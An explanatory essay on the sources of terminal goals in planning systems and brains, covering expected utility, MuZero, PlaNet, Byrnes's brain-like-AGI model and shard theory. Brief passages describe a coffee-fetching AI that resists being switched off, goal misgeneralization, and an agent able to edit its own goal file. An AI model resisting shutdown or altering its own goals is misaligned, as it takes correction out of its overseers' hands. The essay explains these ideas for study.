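# Where a planning system's terminal goals come from

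## What a planner needs before it can prefer one outcome to another

Planning is choosing actions by their predicted consequences. A chess program plans when it works through the replies to a move before making it, and so does a driver who checks the traffic before picking a road. In *Computational Models of Planning*, Geffner (2013) distinguishes planning from two other ways of choosing what to do next. Evolution or a programmer can hardwire a response, as when a robot always backs away from a wall, or a system can learn its responses by trial and error. A planner instead computes its response from a model of the situation, the actions open to it, and a goal. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from a numerical signal of success, researchers call choice based on predicted consequences *model-based* and choice based on stored results of past trial and error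 *model-free*.

The goal differs from the other items in Geffner's list. A system can learn about its situation and its actions by observing and trying things, but it is much less clear that it could learn which outcome to seek this way. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several sources for that preference: a separate and perhaps innate source of scores, values that form inside the learner, the content of the model itself, or reasoning.

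### Probabilities and scores

A *world model* is the learned part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. A *planner* is the process that uses the world model to generate possible courses of action and compare them. To compare them, it needs an *evaluator*, which is whatever scores predicted outcomes or plans as better or worse. An evaluator may be innate, hand-written or learned. It can be a separate component or just a few lines of code inside the planner.

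In the usual formulation the planner picks the action sequence with the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid s, a)\, U(o)$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* a sequence of actions and *o* a possible outcome. The world model supplies *P*, the probability of each outcome given the actions, and the evaluator supplies *U*, the score. *Expected Utility Maximization* on Utilitarianism.net lists these as separate steps, first assigning probabilities to outcomes and then assigning numbers for how good they are, and the probabilities do not determine those numbers.

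An animal or robot might have two plans. Plan A yields water with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. Plan B yields food with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The world model supplies only these probabilities. An evaluator then scores the outcomes, with "nothing" always scoring 0.

| Evaluator | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water 10, food 2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | A |
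| Water 1, food 10 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | B |
| Everything 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The predictions are the same in every row. Plan A scores higher whenever the evaluator rates water at more than five-ninths of the value of food. If it rates the two equally, the probabilities decide the choice in favor of A, but they can do so only because the evaluator already gives both outcomes some value.

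An evaluator produces a tie whenever it gives every outcome, including getting nothing, the same number, whether or not that number is zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the difficulty this creates for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Every way of behaving is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so behaviour alone can never rule that function out. A planner facing a tie may still act, by taking the first plan on its list or choosing at random, but then the tie-breaking rule determines the choice. A better world model would not break the tie. It might raise the estimate for plan A from 0.9 to 0.95, or show that the water is brackish and makes half of those who drink it ill, but illness is another outcome that needs a score.

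### Rewards, values and the two kinds of goal

A *reward function* is the rule that produces the signal a reinforcement learner learns from. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, a thought or a plan. Suppose the reward function gives 10 for drinking and 0 for everything else. A learner at the start of the path to a well gets no reward for being there. But if the path leads to a drink nine times in ten, the value of that spot is 9, ignoring any discount for delay. Because values are predictions of reward, there could be no values without reward.

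A planner can't receive the reward for an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Unless it has access to the reward function itself, it has to rely on a learned prediction of the reward, and that prediction can be wrong.

An agent seeks a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it leads to something else the agent seeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats the two as different types of quantity, like integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts between them. In its example of someone giving a sister penicillin, the decision system has a list of outcomes (she lives, she dies), a list of actions (give the drug, don't), a utility for each outcome, and a probability of each outcome given each action. Only the outcomes are assigned utilities directly; the system uses these and the probabilities to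 calculate an expected utility for giving penicillin.

One possible test for telling terminal values from instrumental ones is to change the learner's beliefs and see which scores change. If the learner finds out that the well is dry, the path to it loses its value at once, but water still scores 10.

A planner with a terminal goal and a decent world model will produce instrumental goals without being given them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, repeat Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Although nobody gave it the goal of self-preservation, the machine has a reason to keep itself running, at least until the coffee arrives, because it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off.

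### Where the score sits in MuZero and PlaNet

The formula keeps *P* and *U* apart. Working systems vary in how far they do.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without knowledge of the rules. MuZero's network has three functions. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the board, into an internal state. The dynamics function takes an internal state and a candidate move, and produces a new internal state and a predicted reward. The prediction function takes an internal state and produces a policy, a set of probabilities over next moves, and a value, an estimate of the reward still to come. A tree search uses these functions to run 800 simulations for each move in the board games and 50 in Atari.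 MuZero then picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search visited it.

The trained network scores outcomes in the same pass that predicts what a move leads to. The environment's rewards determine which outcomes it learns to score highly. Training adjusts the predicted policy towards the moves that the search favoured, the predicted value towards the return that followed, and the predicted reward towards the reward that the environment issued. In board games that reward is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and it arrives on the last move. If the signs were swapped, the same architecture, training procedure and search should produce a system that is skilled at losing. The design isn't limited to games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites follow-up work that includes a version that controls video compression.

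MuZero's world model is unusual in that it only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its internal state to match the true state of the environment, or even to hold enough information to reconstruct the board. A model trained this way may drop whatever has no bearing on winning, which would make it a poor basis for some other goal. Because the evaluator has shaped the world model, removing one and keeping the other may not work.

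PlaNet separates prediction from evaluation more cleanly. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built it to control simulated bodies from camera images, in tasks such as balancing a walker or catching a ball in a cup. PlaNet learns a transition model, which predicts the next internal state from the present one and an action, and a reward model, which predicts the reward in a given state. (An observation model, which reconstructs the image, helps with training but is not used in planning.) To act, PlaNet samples many candidate action sequences, rolls each one forward through the transition model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the best-scoring sequences, samples new ones around them, and repeats. After a few rounds it carries out the first action, takes in a new image and starts over. It has no policy network or value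 network. The transition model contains almost all of *P*, and the reward model contains all of *U*. Hafner and colleagues point out that learned dynamics can be independent of any specific task, and so might carry over to other tasks in the same environment. Giving PlaNet a new task would then require replacing or retraining only the reward model.

Ngo and colleagues use this design to explain an *internally represented goal*. In their definition, a system plans towards such goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet qualifies provided its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes in the environment, rather than a surface feature that happened to accompany reward in training. They say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. They also extend the definition to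 a single network with no labelled reward model, which could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights, but they leave open how far existing networks do this.

Ngo and colleagues use the PlaNet case to warn that better world models can increase *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. The water-and-food numbers show how. Suppose the designer wants food (water 1, food 10), but the reward model has learned the opposite (water 10, food 2). Plan B has a 0.5 chance of reaching food, and plan A has a 0.9 chance of reaching water, which the transition model wrongly puts at 0.05. The planner scores A at 0.5 and B at 1, picks B, and by luck does what the designer hoped, for an expected 5 on the designer's scale. If the designer then corrects the transition model, the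 planner scores A at 9 and picks it, so the more accurate prediction lowers the designer's expected score to 0.9.

### Goals as givens

For much of the history of AI, the programmer typed in the score, so its source was not a research problem. Strips, a planning language from the late 1960s that Geffner uses as his standard case, describes a problem by a set *F* of true-or-false variables, a set *O* of actions, an initial situation *I* and a goal *G*. In one of his examples, an agent starts at location 3 and has to do task 1 at location 1 and task 2 at location 2. The plan is to go to location 1, do task 1, go to location 2 and do task 2. If *G* is changed to task 3, which belongs at location 3, the plan shrinks to a single action, although *F*, *O* and *I* stay the same. Planners of this kind rely on heuristics, which are quick estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. These heuristics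 are related to the value function, and they too require someone to have specified the goal.

In *Where Do Goals Come From*, Carbonell (1982) argued that a complete model of a mind would have to generate its own goals. An AI planner of the day did nothing until an outside party, such as the programmer, gave it a goal. It pursued only that goal and then went idle again. Carbonell listed five possible sources of goals: instrumental goals; internal drives such as hunger and curiosity; social goals, some of them taught; enjoyment; and deliberate reasoning, as when someone settles on a career after long thought. The paper offers a taxonomy without a working program, and it doesn't explain how the basic drives work. It is still useful for its awkward cases, which show that in people an instrumental goal can become terminal. Carbonell remarks that a steady income serves so many purposes that achieving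 it becomes a goal in itself, and that most stamp collectors have stopped thinking about what their stamps would sell for.

Some later AI researchers answered Carbonell's question by adding a separate "goal reasoner" module that watches for surprises and gives the planner new goals. Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, replied that choosing goals can itself be planning. In their grid game, Harvester World, an agent gathers food and avoids an enemy without knowing where everything is. Their planner generates several possible worlds consistent with what the agent has observed, finds the best plan in each, and takes the action with the best average result. In one case, the harvester was heading for food at position 7 when it found food at position 4 and took that home instead. When obstacles sealed off one food source, it switched to another without needing a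 separate module to change its goal.

Paredes and Ruml provide little evidence about which design is better, since two of their three scenarios consisted of a single instance and they did not run a goal reasoner for comparison. Their demonstration is convincing, but it only shows a planner selecting instrumental goals. They decided by hand that delivering food earns 50 points, sharing a cell with the enemy loses 10, and every move loses 1. If they had instead awarded 10 points for encountering the enemy, the same planner could have scored higher by leaving its defender at the base.

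### Three ways for a goal to be outside

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, place the reward outside the agent. They count anything the agent can't change at will as part of its environment, so the boundary between the two usually falls well inside the agent's body, and even muscles and sensors count as environment. The reward does too, even when machinery inside the body computes it, because it defines the agent's task. An agent that could set its own reward at will could maximize it without doing the task. The agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed and find it hard to get, just as a person can fully understand a Rubik's cube and fail to solve it.

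This is a rule for setting up problems well, and it makes reward external by definition, so we can't use it to determine where the goals of an existing animal or program came from. For that, it helps to separate three senses of "outside". A goal is outside a planner *in place* if a separate component computes it, *in origin* if something other than the planner's own reasoning fixed the goal's content, and *in control* if the planner cannot change it.

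Where a goal is located, where it originates, and whether the system can change it can vary separately. MuZero's predicted reward is located inside the system but originates outside it. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a rover with "motivations", such as conserving energy, that acquires the goal of recharging when its battery runs below a threshold. Coddington built this in two ways. In the first, a motivation component outside the planner produces the goal and passes it along. In the second, the motivations are implicit in the planner's own description of its domain. The second version moves the goal inside the planner but changes nothing else, since the designer still decided that a low battery matters, and none of the rover's actions, from navigating to recharging, edits a motivation.

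A designer can easily construct the opposite combination by writing a software agent's goal in a text file and allowing the agent to edit files. The goal is then outside the agent in place and origin, but inside it in control. Carbonell's deliberately chosen career seems to be a goal that originates inside the planner, though anyone persuaded by David Hume's argument that reason alone cannot move us to act will look for an earlier want behind it. If the brain is a learned planner with an innate evaluator attached, thirst is outside the planner in all three senses, even though both are inside the same skull.

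## The view that a separate innate evaluator supplies every terminal goal

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the brain is a learned planner with an innate evaluator attached. On his account, a desire for justice comes from small hardwired circuits, as thirst does, though by a longer route. He set this out in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts first published in 2022 and heavily revised in 2026. The series is about how people could safely build an AI that works on the same principles as the human brain, so he needs a theory of how brains come to want things. He presents the theory as his current belief and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree with it.

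Byrnes divides the brain into regions that *learn from scratch* and regions that don't. A region that learns from scratch produces useless output at the start of life and becomes useful only through experience, like a neural network with random initial weights. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (2026), he puts more than 90% of the human brain in this group, which he calls the *Learning Subsystem*. It includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*. The genome specifies most of its circuits, and Byrnes compares them to the part of a tax program that spells out each tax rule. For example, a mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, such as a diving bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

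### How a thought gets its score

The cycle begins when the cortex, which Byrnes calls the *Thought Generator*, settles on a thought. He uses "thought" broadly to include plans, memories and whatever the person is currently seeing. The senses and the world model limit what the thought can be. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar but can't think that she is doing it. Within those limits, she can recall a tune, plan dinner or decide to stand up.

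Hundreds or perhaps thousands of small learned predictors, the *Thought Assessors*, then take the thought as their input. Each one predicts a particular signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps, crying or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One predicts *valence*, the brain's running judgement of whether the current thought is good or bad. Byrnes calls the set of predictions the *scorecard*.

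The Steering Subsystem's hardwired circuits compute a thought's actual valence from the scorecard and the subsystem's own information about pain, hunger, taste and so on. If the valence is high, the thought grows stronger, stays in mind, and can trigger muscle movements and further thoughts. If the valence is very low, the brain drops the thought and the cortex produces another.

In this account, much of decision-making consists of comparing thoughts that come one after another. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and the thought with the higher valence survives. Byrnes expects the same of any vertebrate. In his example, a fish swimming home to its cave briefly thinks of turning off to a reef, and continues to the cave if the thought of the reef has lower valence. He points to hippocampal recordings suggesting that a rat at a fork in a maze represents one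 route and then the other.

The evaluator in this scheme is only partly innate. The Thought Assessors belong to the Learning Subsystem and start out useless. Evolution supplies the scorecard's headings, the circuits that turn its entries into a valence, and the signals that correct those entries.

Byrnes needs the scorecard because, if the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a learned concept. Even if disliking debt would help an animal's descendants, no inherited circuit could connect to the neurons that represent debt in an adult's cortex. The Steering Subsystem gets around this for simple cues by processing the senses separately, with its own visual processor, the superior colliculus, and its own taste centre in the brainstem. These can detect a slithering snake or a bitter taste, but no pattern on the retina reliably indicates debt.

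With the scorecard, the inherited circuits never have to find the concept. Everybody has a goosebumps predictor but not a debt predictor, so learning has to connect debt to whichever predictors it bears on. Training the predictors doesn't require understanding either. A hardwired circuit can't predict an electric shock, but it can detect one and then send a correction to the fear predictor that failed to anticipate it. Byrnes compares this to a professor correcting the marks of a teaching assistant, who begins by marking at random and gradually gets better.

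### Deferring and overriding

During most of the time someone spends pursuing a goal, nothing innately good is happening. Byrnes's example in *The “Long-Term Predictor”, and TD Learning* (2024) is a man who feels cold, thinks of his cosy sweater, and walks upstairs for thirty seconds to get it. His brainstem has no signal of warmth yet, so something else has to keep him walking.

The answer is a switch. Write *g* for the valence that the Thought Assessor predicts, *h* for the valence that the hardwired circuits compute for themselves, and *v* for the valence that actually governs the thought. In symbols, Byrnes's circuit is roughly

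$$v_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{when deferring} \\ h_t & \text{when overriding} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{error}_t = v_{t+\Delta} - g_t$$

where Δ is a fraction of a second and learning adjusts the Thought Assessor to shrink the error. Suppose the thought of the sweater has a predicted valence of 2. On the stairs the innate circuits defer, so the actual valence is also 2, the man keeps going, and the error is zero. When the sweater is on, circuits for warmth and touch override the prediction and set the valence at 6. The error is now 4, and learning raises the prediction for next time. Byrnes thinks the correction can reach the bottom of the stairs in a single step, because the idea of putting on the sweater was in the man's mind the whole way.

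The innate circuits also override the valence prediction when they react to other entries on the scorecard. For example, an animal short of salt may approach something because it expects to taste salt, even though the valence prediction alone would have kept it away. Byrnes doubts that the brain has a clean two-way switch, and suspects that the actual valence is often a weighted average of the predicted valence and the innate circuits' own value.

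Byrnes applies the same circuit to fear. The psychiatrist David Burns has described how a drama teacher cured his fear of heights by having him stand on top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear stopped, which took about a quarter of an hour. Burns enjoyed working on ladders afterwards. Byrnes suggests that the learned predictor kept sending the signal for terror until a brainstem circuit, with nothing bad happening, forced heart rate and hormones back to normal. The resulting error retrained the predictor. He admits that this is speculation on top of speculation. His explanation fits the story well, but so would many theories in which fear fades when nothing bad follows.

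A standard value function adds up all future reward, whereas Byrnes's circuit estimates only the next override, whenever that arrives. He prefers his version partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. The difference disappears in games like Go, where the only reward comes at the end, and he doesn't think it matters much overall.

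### From a slice of cake to a plan

Byrnes's main example of a goal taking shape is *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake. When somebody first tries a slice, the taste signal goes to the cortex, where it feeds the world model, and separately to the brainstem, where hardwired circuits respond with salivation, hormones and a strongly positive valence. The Thought Assessors had predicted only a mild reaction, so correction signals train them to respond strongly whenever the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" is active in the world model. In effect, a taste circuit that has no representation of cakes has attached a value to a concept. Byrnes calls this step *credit assignment*.

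The eater may have believed beforehand that the cake would be delicious. Byrnes places that belief in the world model and distinguishes it from a visceral expectation, which only the Thought Assessors can supply and which changes mostly through experience. He also gives the example of cocaine, which he knows from reading would cause intense feelings, though the thought of taking it leaves him unmoved. So correctly predicting a reward doesn't by itself create a desire for it.

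Two years later the cake comes to mind again. An idle thought of cake may turn into a possible plan to get some, then a decision, then a call to a bakery, and finally lifting a forkful to the mouth. Much earlier in life, the Thought Assessors learned that thoughts of this kind tend to lead to one another, with the most definite ones coming just before the actual event. Once cake counts as good, so does the whole sequence, with later steps counting as better than earlier ones. Because moving from daydream to plan raises the valence and moving back lowers it, only the forward move tends to stick. The person ends up making a workable plan to eat cake, although no innate circuit contains any information about bakeries.

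One reader objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the concept of eating it far more strongly than looking up a cash machine on the way to buying eggs, even though the lookup is more likely to lead to cake. In response, Byrnes rewrote this part of the series in January 2026. He now says that some signal in the cortex must distinguish a viable plan from a fantasy, and that the Thought Assessors learn to use it, but he takes no position on what the signal is. The account therefore still explains why the thought of cake is attractive better than it explains how the brain recognises that a dull errand will help to get it.

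Innate circuits can interfere with a learned goal after it has formed. Someone who feels sick finds it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even if she knows the nausea will have passed by then. One scorecard entry predicts eating, and while her stomach is upset, the Steering Subsystem lowers the valence of anything that leads to eating. She may still order the cake, either because the learned valence is strong enough or because she thinks of herself as someone with good foresight and that thought scores well.

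### The same mark for means and ends

Byrnes sees no sign that the brain labels goals as terminal or instrumental. When he first owned a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. The thought "take out the phone and check Twitter" had a high valence only because of the Twitter part. After enough repetitions, credit assignment had attached valence to taking out the phone, and he began to do it without knowing why. He thinks the same computation keeps a thought in mind whether the thought scores well as a means or as an end.

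This affects what Byrnes's larger claim can mean. If he deleted his Twitter account and still felt drawn to take out his phone, doing so would count as a terminal goal, at least until the habit faded, because he would still value it after the reason for it was gone. But nobody supposes evolution built in a drive to handle phones. Carbonell's stamp collectors are a longer-lasting example.

So the claim that an innate evaluator supplies every terminal goal must mean that the value of anything a person seeks for its own sake can be traced back through learning to innate signals, even though not every such goal has its own hardwired circuit. In the terms used earlier, Byrnes is saying that terminal goals are outside the planner in origin. Their place is mixed, since learned predictors do much of the scoring by adulthood.

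### Testing the arguments for innate origins

A hunger striker is a hard case for this view. She wants to eat and she wants freedom for her people, but only the wish for freedom feels like her own. Byrnes says that both desires come from innate drives, much as when someone is hungry and sleepy at once. He thinks Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two systems, makes the mistake of matching these feelings to the anatomy by assigning ideals to the cortex and urges to the brainstem.

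Byrnes then has to explain why the striker can plan ahead to protect her strike, for instance by announcing it in public, while her hunger never seems to lead her to plan against it. His short answer is that planning to bind oneself requires thinking about oneself, which brings up thoughts of how one looks to others. Those thoughts trigger social instincts such as pride, which favour the strike. This is plausible for a public protest, but it would be more convincing with evidence that people who care little about others' opinions are also worse at binding themselves to a plan.

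Byrnes's most general argument is a regress. He asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes. If she says that freedom leads to something else, he asks why she cares about that, and so on. Eventually, he argues, something must simply feel good or bad, and that feeling must come from an innate drive.

The first half of this argument is persuasive, though a set of values that support one another in a circle would also stop the questions. The second half doesn't follow from the first. A chain of reasons could stop at something the striker learned to value and now values for itself, as the phone example suggests. Byrnes could reply that the learned value has its own history, which leads back to a drive. But he would then be describing the causes of her reasons rather than the reasons themselves, and those causes also include her parents, her country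 and the books she read. An innate drive, such as one for the approval of admired people, might explain why she could come to care about some cause. Explaining why that cause was freedom and not loyalty to the king would require the rest of her life history. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, which is a separate argument about what reasoning can do.

Another argument, from Byrnes, is that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. A minor objection is that MuZero might drift into arbitrary habits instead, because it trains its policy on the results of its own search. A more serious one is that reward also shapes MuZero's world model. With zero reward, that model would have almost nothing to learn, so the thought experiment removes the world model along with the evaluator.

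PlaNet is a fairer test because its transition model also learns from camera images. With its reward fixed at zero, PlaNet could still learn how a ball swings on a string, but it would score every sequence of actions the same, so Byrnes's point still holds. In both programs, however, the planner gets its scores from a component trained on reward. Switching that component off doesn't show whether every possible learner needs one.

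People with unusual motives are the closest human comparison. Byrnes says that the high-functioning sociopaths he has known understood the world and could learn enough about ethics to pass a quiz on it, but weren't moved by it. If so, a person can know what is right without wanting to do it. The observation is anecdotal, and it leaves open whether the missing motive was innate or learned.

The biological evidence comes mainly from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that drive aggression, and others that drive parenting and sociability. Byrnes expects the same in humans, and concludes that kindness depends on the Steering Subsystem as much as rage does. Chen and Macosko (2026) collect related findings in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. In rodents, stimulating particular cell groups can produce thirst, itch, nausea, and something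 like the experience of social isolation. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame, extreme generosity, and déjà vu.

These results make it hard to maintain that the old parts of the brain handle only crude urges, but they are weaker evidence about terminal goals. A cell group that makes a mouse retrieve its pups might raise the value of having the pups close by, so that the mouse would find new ways to reach them. Or it might just launch a fixed routine without evaluating outcomes, as the bird-detecting circuit does. Thirst is better evidence of a terminal goal because a thirsty animal will use whatever route to water it knows. Stimulating this part of the brain can also produce déjà vu, an experience that has little to do with goals.

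Byrnes doesn't claim to have traced every desire to its innate source. The explanation for wanting cake is fairly complete, but the one for wanting freedom is only a sketch. He says that nobody knows which innate circuits lie behind his occasional urge to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

### How separate the evaluator is

Byrnes warns against treating either subsystem as an agent, so the pair shouldn't be pictured as a clever planner and a stupid master. He describes them as two gears in one machine. The Learning Subsystem can't hold on to a thought that the hardwired circuits score as bad, and the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world and has no explicit goals for the future. A person could conceive a plan to have surgery on her own Steering Subsystem. If the scorecard entries all came out favourably and the hardwired circuits gave the plan a high valence, she would go ahead,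 without either subsystem having outwitted the other. The example also shows that a planner can gain control over an evaluator that originated outside it.

A reader raised a different objection. When the innate circuits defer to the Thought Assessor, the actual valence is a copy of its prediction, so all the information that decides between one thought and the next comes from the Learning Subsystem, even though the signal passes through the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes replied that this is basically right within the simplifications of his model.

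His defence has to be historical: earlier overrides gave the prediction its content, so the innate circuits are still indirectly responsible for it. That seems true, but overrides don't fix the content completely. A pleasant surprise attaches value to whatever concept happens to be active, within some built-in limits. Byrnes repeats the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's story of feeling a fluttering in her stomach on a date and mistaking it for love when she had flu. Similarly, a prizewinner might credit hard work or lucky underwear. Byrnes also thinks that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit, since there is then no error left to assign to a better one. So although the innate evaluator makes it possible to want anything at all, two people with identical innate circuits could end up wanting different things for their own sake.

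Curiosity may not fit this view. Another reader asked whether a drive to reduce prediction error might come from the way the cortex is organised rather than from the hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes answered that when a connection from one region to another does something important, the choice of which region to credit is somewhat arbitrary, though in the examples he has seen, crediting the brainstem and hypothalamus made more sense. If curiosity turned out to be a property of the cortex's learning algorithm, it would be innate but wouldn't come from a separate evaluator.

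### Where the evaluator comes from

If innate circuits explain why people want things, natural selection is the obvious candidate for what produced those circuits. Two sets of computer experiments show how it could build an evaluator without anyone writing down a goal.

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1991) describes a small simulated world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each creature had two neural networks. An action network chose a move from what the creature sensed, and an evaluation network turned the same kind of input into a single number for how good the situation was. A creature inherited both, but only the action network could learn. Learning made a move more likely in similar circumstances if the evaluation rose after it, and less likely if the evaluation fell. The programmers supplied no reward. Creatures that ate well reproduced,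 and those that starved or met a carnivore died, so the evaluation networks in the population changed over generations.

Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together produced populations more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than either did alone. In one population that they ran for much longer, they compared how quickly different genes changed. Early on, selection preserved the genes that made creatures evaluate plants as good, because each creature had to learn to approach them. Later it preserved the genes that made creatures approach plants from birth, and the evaluation genes began to drift. Selection seems to preserve an inherited evaluator only while creatures still have to learn the behaviour it favours.

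Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function evolution ought to favour. Their definition is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim (A(r),\,M)}\big[F(h)\big]$$

An agent *A* learns from a candidate reward function *r* in an environment *M* drawn from those the species encounters. This produces a life history *h*, and the fitness function *F* assigns *h* a number. The best reward function is the one whose learners have the highest average fitness. The agent never has access to *F*.

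They searched a set of candidate reward functions by computer in small grid worlds. In one world, fitness came only from eating, and the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one condition, there was no food until the second half of the agent's life, but the best reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Agents that had opened boxes earlier without benefit already had the skill when food appeared. In another world, the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Fitness still depended only on food, but the best reward functions also depended on thirst. Agents rewarded only for fitness did worse.

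Box-opening is a terminal goal for the agent here, although it is rewarded only because it leads to food. This gives the regress argument a different ending, because the agent's reasons, if it could give any, would stop at "I like opening boxes", while the causes of that liking go back to a selection process that has no goals. The same process also explains why an innate evaluator might contain many separate likes and dislikes, none of which is a desire for descendants.

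How well an evaluator chosen in this way works depends on how closely the present environment matches the past one. Chen and Macosko mention caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou still arrive at the same time of year. The human taste for sugar also evolved in an environment different from today's.

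Neither experiment tested Byrnes's whole architecture. The creatures and agents learned by trial and error in tiny worlds and didn't plan with a learned model. The experiments show that an inherited evaluator can arise without a designer and can make learning more useful. Finding out whether the brain has the kind of evaluator Byrnes describes will take evidence from neuroscience.

### Cell types and the disputed cortex

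Chen and Macosko, whose preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, think the two-subsystem division shows up in the brain's cell types. Recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they express, show the greatest diversity deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist mostly of the same few kinds of cell, copied many times. Researchers had long expected the cortex to be especially diverse, and one estimate gave it a thousand types.

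The preprint describes a power law, *T* ∝ *N*<sup>α</sup>, where *T* is the number of cell types in a region and *N* is the number of neurons. α is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning algorithm can grow by repeating its parts, as an artificial network does when engineers add more of the same units, but that innate behaviours need custom parts. Swallowing alone requires activating dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway. Chen and Macosko also describe the steering regions as the animal's reward function.

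The cell counts fit Byrnes's picture, but this last step goes beyond them. Swallowing is complicated and innate, and it doesn't evaluate anything. The retina, which the preprint describes as having dozens of specialised cell types, mostly processes images. Many cell types suggest many specialised jobs, but we can't tell from the counts how many of those jobs involve deciding what is good. The preprint also isn't independent support, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and for helping with the writing.

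Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* credits Byrnes with a remarkable synthesis of the literature. Its author had already proposed a similar idea in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which are scores that a learning system tries to reduce, to train different parts of the cortex. Byrnes thinks Randall O'Reilly and other neuroscientists who model the brain as a learning network would probably accept most of his learning-from-scratch hypothesis. He also sees a parallel in fruit flies, where smell signals go both to a learning centre, the mushroom body, and to a separate region, the lateral horn, which he compares to the Steering Subsystem.

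On the other side, Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains evolved modules for particular tasks, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of human thought. Other researchers compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has pretrained. All of them would probably deny that the cortex starts from nothing. The evidence from infancy can be read either way. Newborns turn towards faces, which may reflect innate knowledge, though Byrnes attributes it to a brainstem mechanism that directs the eyes while the cortex learns what a face is.

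The dispute mainly affects his claim that a separate evaluator supplies every terminal goal. If the cortex contained some concepts from birth, in predictable places, inherited circuits could connect to them directly, and the brain would have less need of a scorecard. Evolution might also have built a few preferences into the world model itself. Those preferences would still be innate, but they wouldn't come from a separate evaluator.

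## The view that reward shapes values inside the learner without becoming their object

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, start from much the same picture of the brain as Byrnes, but they focus on how rewards change the learner rather than on the innate circuits that issue them. In 2022 they proposed that reward strengthens whatever computations were active when it arrived, and that a person's values are the accumulated result. They call these values *shards* and the account *shard theory*.

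*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines shards as influences on decision-making that reinforcement forms and particular contexts activate. In its example, someone's reward centre becomes active when she sees a friend smile. Credit assignment then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. This creates a friendship shard, which affects her later decisions when friends are around or come to mind.

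This shard favours plans that involve the friend. It does not particularly favour plans that activate the reward centre, because thoughts about the reward centre played no part in producing the smile. People value their friends for years before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and many never learn it.

A planner that evaluates plans with shards may value the same outcome differently at different times, whereas *U* in the expected-score formula always gives it the same number. A man reading his bank statement may decide to lend his brother no more money, then lend him some an hour later when the brother asks in person. His predictions haven't changed, but his brother's presence has activated other values. This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory, since almost any behaviour fits some combination of shards. To test it, researchers would need independent evidence of which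 rewards a person received and what she was thinking about at the time.

### What the genome can't point to

Turner's case for learned values rests partly on the limit on inherited values that Byrnes illustrates with debt. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner compares the genome's problem to finding the concept "tree" in a trained neural network, which seems hard even when every weight can be inspected. He infers that the genome can't hardcode a fear of death or many other values and biases.

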